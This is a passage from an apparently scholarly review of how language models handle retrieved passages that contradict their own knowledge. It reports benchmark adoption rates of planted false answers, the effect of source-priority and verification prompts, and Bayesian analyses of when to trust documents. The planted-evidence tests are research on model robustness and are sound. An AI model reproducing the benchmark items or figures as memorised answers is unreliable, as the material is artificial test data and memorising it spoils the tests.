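| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 98.0% | 91.3% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
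| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 83.3% | 78.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 52.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the sentence appeared alone, the subject's popularity made almost no difference to adoption, except for Llama 4 Maverick. When the model's own answer appeared in an earlier turn, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer about 24 percentage points less often for the most viewed subjects than for the least viewed. The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts, but its results table lists it for the least viewed group.

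In a finer-grained regression on page views, each tenfold increase in views cut the odds of adoption by about 59% for Claude. Starting from a 95% adoption rate, one such increase would lower the rate to about 89% and a second to about 76%. The effect was similar for GPT-5.5, Llama and DeepSeek. It was less certain for Gemini because it lost statistical significance when answers matching neither source were counted as a separate category.

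Jeripity Venkata also counted Wikidata edits, but they did not help predict adoption once he accounted for popularity. He suggests that edits matter less for PopQA because most of its facts, such as who directed a film, never change. His count also covers every edit to a subject's entry, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

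Page views are a rough proxy for how well a model knows a fact. Each group includes questions that the model got wrong, so Claude's 71.7% is not an adoption rate for facts it knew. If the models knew more of the popular facts, part of the decline could be because they give up correct answers less readily than wrong ones, and the regression did not control for this. Each document was also a single sentence with no source or supporting detail, and many of the subjects came from film and other creative work.

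The scoring looked for matching strings of at least six characters, so it can miss short surnames. For example, a reply of just "Nolan" would not count as naming Christopher Nolan. DeepSeek's low rates need particular care because 25.5% of its answers in the third situation matched neither source. Another 53.4% adopted the planted answer, so DeepSeek kept its own only about 21% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the second and third situations to the structure of the conversation alone, but his prompts also differ in wording. Only the third includes a warning that a new source disagrees, which could make a model more careful even if it had not already given an answer. A fair comparison would include the same warning in all three.

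### Whether confidence matters without a stated answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that how well a model knows a fact predicts resistance mainly when its stored answer competes directly with the document. With a single document and no stated answer, he expects the document's quality to matter most. ClashEval's results also show that models resist more on facts they know well, but they show that this doesn't require a stated answer. Its prompts contained one passage and a question, with no reminder of the model's earlier answer, and adoption still fell as confidence rose.

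The two studies may differ largely because they left adoption rates different amounts of room to fall. GPT-4o rejected many of ClashEval's planted answers, so its adoption rate could vary considerably with confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted Jeripity Venkata's lone sentences almost every time. When the model had already stated its answer, the odds of adoption were eight times lower for the most viewed subjects than for the least viewed. If its true adoption rate with the sentence alone were 99.8% for the least viewed subjects, the same eightfold drop in the odds would leave 98.4% for the most viewed, very close to the 98.7% he observed. The 150 questions in each group could easily be too few to detect an effect of that size.

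Llama 4 Maverick's results support this explanation. With the sentence alone, its adoption rate was the furthest below the ceiling of any model, and the rate fell by 23 points from the least viewed group to the most viewed, although the model had not stated an answer first. Most of the questions on which it resisted were ones it had answered correctly. Models in *When to Trust Context* also resisted large errors on questions they knew well without having stated an answer first.

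Kumaran and colleagues separated the two influences more cleanly by showing Gemma its first answer in some trials and hiding it in others. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see its first choice and 85.0% if it couldn't. Confidence still predicted switching when the answer was hidden, as the thresholds in the earlier table show. Even then, Gemma could see its first answer listed as one of the two options, whereas a model reading an ordinary retrieved passage has no such list. The multiple-choice test of memory strength also lists the model's own answer among the options.

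Once a model has stated an answer, some of its resistance to conflicting evidence may have little to do with what it knows. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that models' earlier answers influence their later ones even when no one asks them to be consistent. Removing a single direction (one pattern in the numbers a model computes) from each model's internal activity eliminated the effect in all 22 models tested. A tendency towards consistency would also make models keep wrong answers.

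Simple copying can't fully explain this, however. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes displayed the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when it was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right. Repeating the experiment with facts of varying popularity would show how much of the resistance Jeripity Venkata found comes from stored knowledge.

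Newer models don't always adopt a false claim, even when they haven't stated an answer first. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered one statement in a passage and tested each model only on items it already knew. On trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time when told to trust the documents and about 8% when allowed to rely on its own knowledge. By contrast, GPT-5.5 had adopted the false claims in almost all of Jeripity Venkata's lone sentences.

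The models, questions and passages all differ, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. The edited passages may have contained leftover clues to the true answer. Both instructions also told the model what to do if the documents seemed wrong, which may have led it to use its own knowledge even without a stated answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found a related pattern, in which every model was much more likely to keep its stored answer when its response pointed out the conflict.

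Adoption rates of 8–20% could also rise or fall enough to show whether confidence makes a difference. Sorting the *RAG-Stress* questions by each model's prior confidence would test this more directly than adding a stated answer, because an ordinary RAG prompt presents the question and the documents together.

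## How instructions decide which source wins

Many RAG prompts don't specify what the model should do when a retrieved passage contradicts what it learned in training. A source-priority instruction tells the model which of the two to follow. In several studies, changing this instruction while keeping the passages the same had a larger effect on how often models adopted misleading evidence than the size of the error or the model's confidence did.

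### ClashEval's strict, standard and loose prompts

*How faithful are RAG models?* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an earlier version of the ClashEval paper, compared three prompts on GPT-4. The standard prompt told the model to use the retrieved context. The strict prompt told it to stick to the context and not rely on previous knowledge. The loose prompt told it to consider the context but use "reasonable judgment based on what you know".

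GPT-4 followed the passage more often under the strict prompt than under the standard one at every level of prior confidence. Under the loose prompt, it followed the passage much less often when it was confident, which explains the steeper slope mentioned earlier. The loose prompt leaves the choice to the model, so the model's confidence has more influence. Even under the strict prompt, GPT-4 sometimes gave its own answer instead of the passage's.

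The comparison covers one model from early 2024, GPT-4. It measures only how often the model followed the passage, so we can't tell whether the loose prompt also made it reject correct passages.

### The same false sentence under opposite instructions

Jeripity Venkata tested a starker contrast between instructions on five newer models. For 100 PopQA questions, he showed each model the same false sentence under two instructions. The first was to answer only from the document, without prior knowledge. The second was to use its own knowledge and not the document, with a warning that the document might contain errors.

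With the document-only instruction, the published adoption rate was 100% for every model. With the own-knowledge instruction, it ranged from 6.1% to 70.8%. These rates leave out answers that matched neither source. The paper also gives adoption by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and from the two sets of figures one can work out what happened to all 100 questions under the own-knowledge instruction:

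| Model | Published adoption rate | Gave the planted answer | Kept its prior answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini's rate, for example, is 11.8%, because 51 of its answers matched one of the two sources and 6 of those were the planted answer. The instruction mostly stopped Gemini from repeating the false sentence, but almost half of its answers matched neither source. Some of these may be refusals or new guesses, since the 100 questions include ones the models could not answer from memory.

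Without any instruction, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted more than 97% of such sentences, so they behaved much as they do when told to use only the document. Gemini adopted about 96% even when its own answer appeared in an earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Gemini defers to documents by default and can resist them when told to. The low count of planted answers supports this, but it doesn't show that Gemini answered from its training instead.

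Llama and DeepSeek followed the own-knowledge instruction much less reliably, and familiarity with the subject again affected their answers. Llama adopted the planted answer on 55.9% of questions about the least viewed subjects and 27.3% of those about the most viewed. For DeepSeek, the rates were 76.5% and 39.4%.

A single unsupported sentence is probably easier to disregard than a full passage. In the plausibility tests described earlier, GPT-5.2 gave its established answer only 33.7% of the time when told to ignore a plausible contradicting passage. Neither of these two instructions would suit most RAG systems, because a model gains nothing from retrieval if it must ignore the document and can't catch errors if it must ignore its own knowledge.

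### FutureBench's passages and prompts

*FutureBench*, which Yi-Cheng Lai and Hen-Hsen Huang released in November 2026, tests instructions that let a model use both sources. It has 3,629 questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

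Each model first answers every question once in a closed-book probe. It then answers with each of three matched passages, one true, one false and one that lacks the answer. In one example, the question is whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. The true passage names Xavier Becerra and the false one Julian Castro. All prompts use the same passages, so a more convincing false passage can't explain a difference in results between prompts.

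A judge model labels each response as adopting the planted answer, matching the true answer, abstaining, or giving another wrong answer. The true answer counts as correct even when the prompt gives the passage priority.

The main prompts differ in several ways at once:

| Prompt | If the sources disagree | Checking | If the passage lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Give the answer the model believes is correct | None | Use own knowledge |
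| Passage-first | Prefer the passage | None | Use own knowledge |
| Verify | Treat the passage as the primary basis | Check that it is sufficient, relevant and consistent | Abstain |
| Soft | Prefer own knowledge if the passage seems incorrect | Weigh the passage against own knowledge | Use own knowledge |
| Adversarial-Aware | Trust own knowledge | None, but a warning that the passage may be deliberately misleading | Use own knowledge |

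The baseline prompt includes a warning that the passage may be incorrect and allows the model's own belief to override it, so it is closer to ClashEval's loose prompt than to the standard one. Moving from the baseline to Verify therefore adds a check, but it also reverses which source has priority and makes abstention the fallback instead of the model's own knowledge.

To compare two prompts, Lai and Huang follow each question from one to the other. Let $b$ be the number of questions on which the model adopts the planted answer only under the new prompt, $c$ the number on which it does so only under the old one, and $N$ the number of questions with results for both. The change in adoption, in percentage points, is

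$$\Delta = \frac{100\,(b-c)}{N}$$

For o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, 976 questions about pre-cutoff events moved into adoption when Verify replaced the baseline, and 6 moved out. Two of the 1,827 questions lacked a complete pair of labels, so

$$\Delta = \frac{100\,(976-6)}{1825} \approx 53.2$$

Another 612 questions led to adoption under both prompts and 231 under neither, so they don't affect the difference between the prompts. The counts of questions that switched in each direction also show how one-sided a change is. DeepSeek-V3's adoption rate rose by 6.9 points because 188 questions switched to adoption, even though 62 switched away from it.

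### When checking the passage makes adoption more common

On pre-cutoff events, Verify raised adoption in all five models and lowered their accuracy when the passage was true:

| Model | Adoption: baseline | Adoption: Verify | Accuracy with true passage: baseline | Accuracy with true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
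| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Adoption of the planted answer increased most in GPT-5.1 and o4-mini, which had adopted it least under the baseline. GPT-5.1 newly adopted the planted answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly under the baseline. For o4-mini, the figure was 707 of 976.

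The check may have failed because a misleading passage can pass every test on its list. A fluent passage about Julian Castro's nomination, for example, is relevant to the question, contains an answer and doesn't contradict itself. Verify lets the model use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions, but the passage remains the primary basis for the answer.

With true passages, the models mostly failed by abstaining, which accounted for 536 of the 550 correct answers that GPT-5.1 lost. A model could adopt the false passage and abstain on the true one for the same question. When asked which caucus Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini answered correctly with each passage under the baseline. Under Verify, it adopted the false passage's "Freedom First Caucus" and abstained when the true passage gave the right name, the America First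 Caucus. GPT-5.1 made the same two errors on 186 of the 958 questions it had answered correctly with each passage.

Some of the abstentions may be reasonable. Because the automatic check only matches words, a true passage can mention the America First Caucus without making clear who tried to form it. A model can fill that gap from memory under the baseline but has to abstain under Verify. The five models' accuracies with true passages were close under Verify, at 56–66%, as one would expect if they were failing on the same weak passages. Human review of those passages would show how much of the loss the prompt caused.

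Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, which raises a similar doubt about the labels. A second judge, GPT-5.1, agreed with it on 92.0% of 200 responses drawn equally from the four labels, and on 99.4% of 6,314 responses from a later comparison. However, GPT-5.1 is also one of the tested models, and no person checked the disagreements. Because Gemini scored the responses to both prompts, many of its errors should cancel when the two are compared. Judging errors on this scale could affect a difference of a few points but could hardly explain o4-mini's 53-point change.

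### Events after the training cutoff

On post-cutoff events the models had few correct answers to give up. Without a passage, they answered only 1.3–10.0% of the questions correctly. Here Verify lowered adoption in three of the six models, made no significant difference in two and raised it only in o4-mini:

| Model | Adoption: baseline | Adoption: Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% |
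| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% |

The reductions came almost entirely from abstentions. Claude stopped adopting the planted answer on 247 questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered only 4 correctly. Abstaining is about the best a model can do when it doesn't know the answer. But Claude also used true passages less often, and its accuracy with them fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

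Lai and Huang then tried to separate the check from the priority rule, using the 902 most recent questions. They could not include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the full comparison. The other five models adopted the planted answer at these rates:

| Prompt | o4-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Passage-first | 97.3% | 96.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% |
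| Verify | 95.6% | 79.2% | 92.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Soft | 69.0% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 92.7% |

The passage-first instruction, which did not ask for a check, raised adoption in every model. Switching from that instruction to Verify lowered adoption in every model. For o4-mini, adoption rose 15.1 points under the passage-first instruction and fell only 1.8 points after the switch. For Llama, it rose 6.0 points and then fell 17.5, ending below the baseline.

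The second step, from passage-first to Verify, does not isolate the effect of checking. Passage-first lets the model fall back on its own knowledge, whereas Verify instructs it to abstain, and much of the prompts' other wording differs too. When models avoided adopting a false passage, they mostly did so by abstaining, so the abstention rule may account for a good part of the drop. Adding only the check to the passage-first prompt, with the rest of the wording unchanged, would show how much the check contributes.

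The comparison also covers only post-cutoff events, because Lai and Huang did not run passage-first on the older questions, where Verify made results worse. The priority rule is the most likely cause of o4-mini's 53-point rise on those questions, but nobody has measured the rule's effect separately from the check's.

Results from two other checking prompts make it less likely that the priority rule alone explains the higher adoption. Both prompts told o4-mini to use the passage if it seemed reliable and its own knowledge otherwise, without declaring the passage primary. Adoption on the 902 questions was still 89.5% with the short version and 93.0% with the longer one, compared with 82.3% at baseline. Perhaps when the model has little to compare a passage with, asking whether the passage is reliable mostly leads the model to conclude that it is.

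### Warning the model about false passages

The Adversarial-Aware prompt tells the model that the passage may be deliberately misleading and that its own knowledge takes precedence. Lai and Huang tested it on questions about pre-cutoff events. For each model, they used the questions it had answered correctly under the baseline but switched to the planted answer under Verify. The Adversarial-Aware prompt restored the right answer on 546 of GPT-5.1's 552 questions (98.9%). DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest share, at 141 of 171 (82.5%).

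These recovery rates are slightly inflated because they cover only questions answered correctly with the baseline prompt. The warning also did well when compared with the baseline, which is a harder test. On known items, it reduced adoption from 33.1% to 12.9% in GPT-5.1 and from 63.2% to 29.8% in DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point in every model.

The loss of accuracy may not stay this small on questions where the passage is right and the model's memory is out of date. When a true passage agrees with what the model remembers, the model can distrust the passage and still give the same answer. On the 902 recent questions, the warning lowered o4-mini's adoption from 82.3% under the baseline to 75.2%, but it also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Pham Van and Tran argue that any fixed priority between sources, including one that favors the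 model's own knowledge, will be wrong in some deployments.

Another prompt instructed o4-mini to work out its own answer first, compare it with the passage and keep its own answer if the two disagreed. Adoption on the same 902 questions was 84.1%, no better than the baseline. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a model's own answer in an earlier turn often reduced adoption. Here, however, o4-mini could answer few of the questions on its own, and the prompt allowed it to write only its final answer, so it never stated its initial one.

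A milder instruction also helped in Chen and colleagues' *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to use the context but override it when it conflicted with established facts. Accuracy on 2,250 false passages rose from 63.0% to 73.5%. Almost all of the gain came from passages with swapped names or logical contradictions. The gain was about one point or less for shifted dates and distracting evidence, so this kind of instruction seems to help mainly when the model can recognise the conflict.

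Adding steps to the prompt did not improve accuracy by itself. Chen and colleagues also tested a five-step prompt made of filler tasks, such as restating the question and listing the names in it. Accuracy fell to 40.1%, although some of that loss may come from answers in a format the scoring program could not read. Their full method asks the model to set out the two answers, find the claim on which they differ and resolve the conflict. It reached 78.1%, but it lowered accuracy on the original passages from 84.9% to 67.2%, a serious drawback if most of a system's documents are sound.

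Models can also follow a misleading passage despite a warning, even when they know the correct answer. *When Context Misleads* (2026) prompted models to put the correct answer first and treat possibly misleading context with scepticism. On CounterFact, a benchmark of altered facts, one model scored 92.8% without the context and 36.0% with it. The warning may still have helped, since the model might have scored even lower without it.

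### Changing a single clause

Changing only the source-priority instruction in a prompt is a cleaner way to measure its effect. Zhou and colleagues did this with 15 systems in *RAG-Stress*. They told the model either to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken, or to prefer its own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

On known items, the clause favouring the documents raised adoption by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points across three sets of questions. Adoption rose for every system and every position of the false statement in the passage. With two paraphrases of each clause, the gap was 10.8–11.6 points in one model and 7.8–9.3 in another, which suggests that the models were responding to the rule's meaning rather than its exact wording.

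With unedited passages, the choice of clause made almost no difference to average accuracy. A separate run on 500 questions tested whether relying more on the documents at least corrected more wrong answers. In two small open models, the stricter clause raised adoption of planted answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points with no clear gain in corrections, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a gain.

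These gaps are far smaller than the 53 points for o4-mini in *FutureBench* or the near-total reversal for GPT-5.5 in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The clauses are milder than his pair of instructions and add no new check or abstention rule. The material also differs. A *RAG-Stress* prompt can include several passages, only one of which contains an edited statement, so the others may still support the true answer. This could explain why GPT-5.6 adopted only about 20% of the planted answers even when told to follow documents that looked mistaken. The 11–14 points are the better estimate of one clause's effect, but only for prompts and passages of this kind.

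### Comparing adoption rates from different prompts

An adoption rate depends on the prompt as well as the model, so changing the prompt can change how models rank. The table gives adoption rates on the known items in *FutureBench*, which cover events before the cutoff. Each figure in the Verify column is the baseline rate plus the published change.

| Model | Baseline | Verify | Adversarial-Aware |
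|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |

With the baseline prompt, o4-mini adopted far fewer planted answers than any other model. With the Verify prompt, it did no better than Llama 4 Maverick, whose baseline adoption rate was more than three times o4-mini's. DeepSeek-V3 with the warning adopted fewer planted answers than GPT-5.1 with the baseline prompt, so a comparison of two systems with different prompts could easily favour the model that adopts more planted answers when both use the same prompt.

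Differences in instructions seriously complicate comparisons between benchmarks. GPT-4o's 60.8% on ClashEval came from a prompt that told it to use the context but gave no rule for conflicts. Comparing that figure with the rate of a newer model that had been given a warning would attribute any effect of the warning to the model itself. Both tests would need at least the same source-priority instruction and the same rule about when to abstain.

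## When following the document is the better policy

Retrieval exists because models don't know, or misremember, much of what people ask them, so adopting the document's answer is often right. On ClashEval's news questions, correct passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 8.8% to 97.1%. A model's confidence may not show which questions it could answer without the document. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026), answers from memory were right 1.0% of the time in the least confident tenth of cases and only 24.1% in the most confident tenth, while answers from retrieved text were right 73–85% of the time.

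A test made mostly of false passages hides the benefit of following the document. Wu and colleagues caution that they included far more errors than a normal collection would contain, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. Whether a model should defer to a document depends on what the user wants to know and how often the document is right when the two disagree.

### One answer, two scores

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) includes a counterfactual task in which the prompt tells the model to use only the information in the context, and a false answer planted there counts as correct. The task uses about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a grade-school science dataset, each paired with several paragraphs of evidence that a language model invented for a wrong option. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood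 and shipbuilders who used magnetised timber, so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic, and a model that answers "wood is buoyant" fails.

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. With the invented passages, it gave the planted answer on 47.5%, which Ming and colleagues consider poor because people could find that answer in the text 95% of the time. ClashEval would count those same answers as failures. On the questions it could answer from memory, GPT-4o must have adopted the planted answer between about 45% and 49% of the time, since it got only 3.7% of the questions wrong without a passage. That is lower than its 60.8% on ClashEval, although FaithEval's prompt is much stricter. A claim that wood is magnetic is probably easier to reject than a slightly wrong dose, which may explain the lower rate.

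The two standards also differ on passages that lack the answer. FaithEval has a separate task in which the model should reply "unknown" when given such a passage, even if it could answer from memory. Cheng and colleagues counted it as a loss when models replied "unknown" to questions they could answer. Their prompt had told the models to combine the documents with their own knowledge, so each scoring rule fits the instructions the models were given.

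Ming and colleagues argue that answers the document doesn't support erode trust and could do serious harm in healthcare, finance and law. Their argument is strongest when the question is about the document itself. Someone who asks how much notice a contract requires wants the figure in that contract, however unusual, and a model that gives the customary figure instead has made a bad mistake. Following the document also makes a system easier to maintain, because people can fix a wrong answer by editing the page it came from.

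When a user asks about the world and the document is only a way of finding out, the answer should be judged by whether it is true. People who searched for how to keep cheese on a pizza wanted a method that works, not a Reddit user's old joke. An adoption rate therefore measures a fault only if the user hasn't asked what the document says. FaithEval's prompt does ask for this, while ClashEval's standard prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should follow the document.

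Researchers are still building some systems that favour retrieved passages and others that favour the model's own knowledge. *FIDES* (2026) describes a method meant to make models follow an altered passage rather than what they have memorised. *NOVA* (2026) trains models to fall back on their own knowledge in a conflict, but acknowledges that the passages may be right and the model's knowledge out of date. It aims to prevent overconfidence when the evidence is unreliable, rather than to pick the right source every time.

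### How often the document has to be right

Copying the document can be the best policy even when answers are judged on accuracy. Assume that exactly one source is right in each conflict, and let $p$ be the share of conflicts in which the document is right. Weighting the ClashEval rates from Wu and colleagues by $p$ and $1-p$ then gives the share of conflicts each model would answer correctly. GPT-4o was right in 90.3% of cases when only the document was right and in 32.7% when only its prior answer was right. For Claude Opus, the figures were 90.1% and 58.5%.

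$$\text{GPT-4o:}\quad 0.903\,p + 0.327\,(1-p) = 0.327 + 0.576\,p$$

$$\text{Claude Opus:}\quad 0.901\,p + 0.585\,(1-p) = 0.585 + 0.316\,p$$

A program that copied every document perfectly would score $p$, and one that always gave the model's prior answer would score $1-p$.

| Conflicts in which the document is right | GPT-4o | Claude Opus | Always copy | Always use prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
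| 30% | 50.0% | 68.0% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 61.5% | 74.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 78.8% | 83.8% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 90% | 10% |

Always copying the document's answer is more accurate than GPT-4o when $p$, the share of documents that are correct, exceeds about 0.77, and more accurate than Claude Opus when it exceeds about 0.86. Ignoring every document is more accurate than GPT-4o when $p$ is below about 0.43, and more accurate than Opus when it is below about 0.32. These thresholds are calculated from ClashEval's mix of errors and assume that the copier never misreads a document. If it misread one correct document in twenty, the copying thresholds would rise to about 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Opus.

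The share $p$ refers to conflicts, which can differ greatly from the share of all documents that are right. Suppose a share $s$ of documents are right, the model knows a share $k$ of the answers, and documents are wrong equally often on known and unknown questions. Then

$$p = \frac{s\,(1-k)}{s\,(1-k) + (1-s)\,k}$$

GPT-4o answered 46.7% of ClashEval's questions correctly without a document, so always copying the document would be more accurate than letting the model choose between the document and its own answer if more than about 75% of documents were right. On the news questions, where it answered 8.8% correctly, the threshold falls to about 25%. On FaithEval's science questions, where it answered 96.3% correctly, the threshold rises to nearly 99%. These estimates assume that GPT-4o chooses between sources equally well in every subject, which is unlikely, but the thresholds are far enough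 apart that their order would hold even if the estimates were considerably off. If 95% of a collection's documents are right, copying is therefore the better policy for recent news but not for school science.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) estimated $p$ for real searches in *Astute RAG*. They took 1,000 questions from four standard datasets and retrieved ten passages for each through Google Search. About 70% of the passages did not contain the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge conflicted with the retrieved text on 19.2% of the questions. The text was right in 52.6% of these conflicts and the model in 47.4%. Always copying the text would therefore get 52.6% of conflicts right, while a model with GPT-4o's ClashEval rates would get 63% right and one with Opus's rates would get 75%.

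Always following the document therefore looks like a poor policy for familiar questions and open web search. But the estimate covers one model from 2024, and some of the conflicts may have come from irrelevant passages rather than false ones. $p$ should be much higher for recent events or for a company's own records.

### Why a fixed rule can't suit every collection

Pham Van and Tran make a general argument from the same idea in *Don't Pick a Winner*. They award +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $2q-1$, so a system should answer only if $q$ is above one half.

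Their first step is to treat a conflict as a problem for Bayes' rule. Let $R_c$ mean that the context is right and $R_m$ that the model is right. Given a conflict $K$ and some evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(R_c \mid E, K)}{P(R_m \mid E, K)} \;=\; \frac{P(R_c \mid K)}{P(R_m \mid K)} \;\times\; \frac{P(E \mid R_c, K)}{P(E \mid R_m, K)}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning how often the model is correct compared with the document when the two conflict in this collection. The second is the strength of the evidence in the particular case. Suppose a model gives the same answer six times out of six, and that this happens four times as often when the model is correct as when the document is. If the two sources are correct equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the model. If the document is correct in nine conflicts out of ten, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 4 in favour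 of the document.

The next step concerns rules that ignore the prior odds, such as "follow the document" or "trust your memory". Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts whose answer is right. If a rule scores $S(1)$ on right contexts and $S(0)$ on wrong ones, its overall score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

This is a straight line in $\pi$, like the formulas for GPT-4o and the copier above. The best achievable score at each $\pi$ is the highest of all such lines, so it forms a convex curve, which never bends downwards. A rule that is best for only some values of $\pi$ falls below the curve at the others.

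The argument relies on the assumption that only the proportion of right contexts changes between collections, not the characteristics of the right or wrong contexts. It is also nearly true by definition, since the best possible score can't be lower than any one rule's score. Pham Van and Tran describe their results as short consequences of Bayes' rule. The lesson is still useful in practice because many RAG systems have no setting for how reliable their documents are.

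Their last step explains why the amount of disagreement can't replace that setting. Suppose the right answer is Germany, and a model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.9 and "Taiwan" 0.1 without a passage, and the reverse with one. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, is 0.37. If the model instead favoured Taiwan from memory and Germany with the passage, the passage would be right, but the divergence would still be 0.37 because swapping the two distributions never changes it. Large divergences could still be more common in practice when one particular source is right, but the near-identical averages reported earlier for right and wrong prior answers suggest that they aren't.

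AdaCAD is a method that boosts the words the context makes more likely, and boosts them more when the context changes the model's predictions more. Pham Van and Tran gave Llama-3.1-8B wrong contexts for 267 questions it could answer from memory. With an ordinary prompt, it answered wrongly 19.9% of the time and mostly abstained. With AdaCAD, it answered wrongly 69.7% of the time. But when the contexts were right, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method they tried with that model.

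### GRACE, and a test on ClashEval

Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark of questions about facts in Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of the relevant facts. One is correct, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces the right answer with a wrong one, and one contains both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 675 questions.

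| Method | Right context | Wrong context | All four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 70.5 | −63.9 | 22.6 |
| USC (samples several answers and picks the most consistent) | 71.6 | −56.9 | 29.4 |
| Astute RAG (compares documents with passages the model writes) | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.7 |
| GenRead (ignores the documents) | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system, $\pi = 0.25$ | 64.3 | 17.9 | 45.3 |

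Their system first has the model write short notes of what it knows, six times over. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reads the notes with the context and reports each source's answer, and a second trained program, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate is right. The operator supplies $\pi$, which shifts the probability of any answer taken from the context:

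$$\operatorname{logit} P'(a) = \operatorname{logit} P(a) + \operatorname{logit} \pi - \operatorname{logit} \pi_0$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} x = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$, and $\pi_0 = 0.25$ is the share of right contexts in the selector's training data. If the operator raises $\pi$ from 0.25 to 0.75, an answer that had a probability of 50% now has a probability of 90%. The system gives the most probable answer if its probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise abstains.

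Pham Van and Tran also mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and set $\pi$ to the true share of right contexts in each mix. With Qwen, their system beat the best rival by about 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were right and by 21 when half were. At 99%, the lead was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. When nearly every document is right, a simple reader does about as well and takes 0.07 seconds per question, compared with 5.2 for their system.

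The advantage at lower shares may be smaller in practice, because the system was developed on these questions and many of GRACE's planted errors are absurd, such as a parcel company owning Barbie. Operators also don't know the true share, but they could estimate it to within about ten percentage points by checking 100 randomly chosen contexts by hand.

ClashEval was a harder test because the selector was trained on database facts, not prose. Pham Van and Tran registered their hypotheses and scoring before running the system on 10,942 records, 89% of which had an altered passage. They added the improved selector, whose results appear here, in an amendment written before they had read any outputs.

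| Method | Qwen: all | Qwen: original passages | Qwen: altered passages | Llama: all | Llama: original passages | Llama: altered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham Van and Tran's system | −22.5 | 83.2 | −36.1 | −29.1 | 44.8 | −38.6 |
| Astute RAG | −22.2 | 57.8 | −32.5 | −32.8 | 48.9 | −43.3 |
| GenRead | −35.9 | −38.5 | −35.5 | −9.5 | −9.1 | −9.5 |
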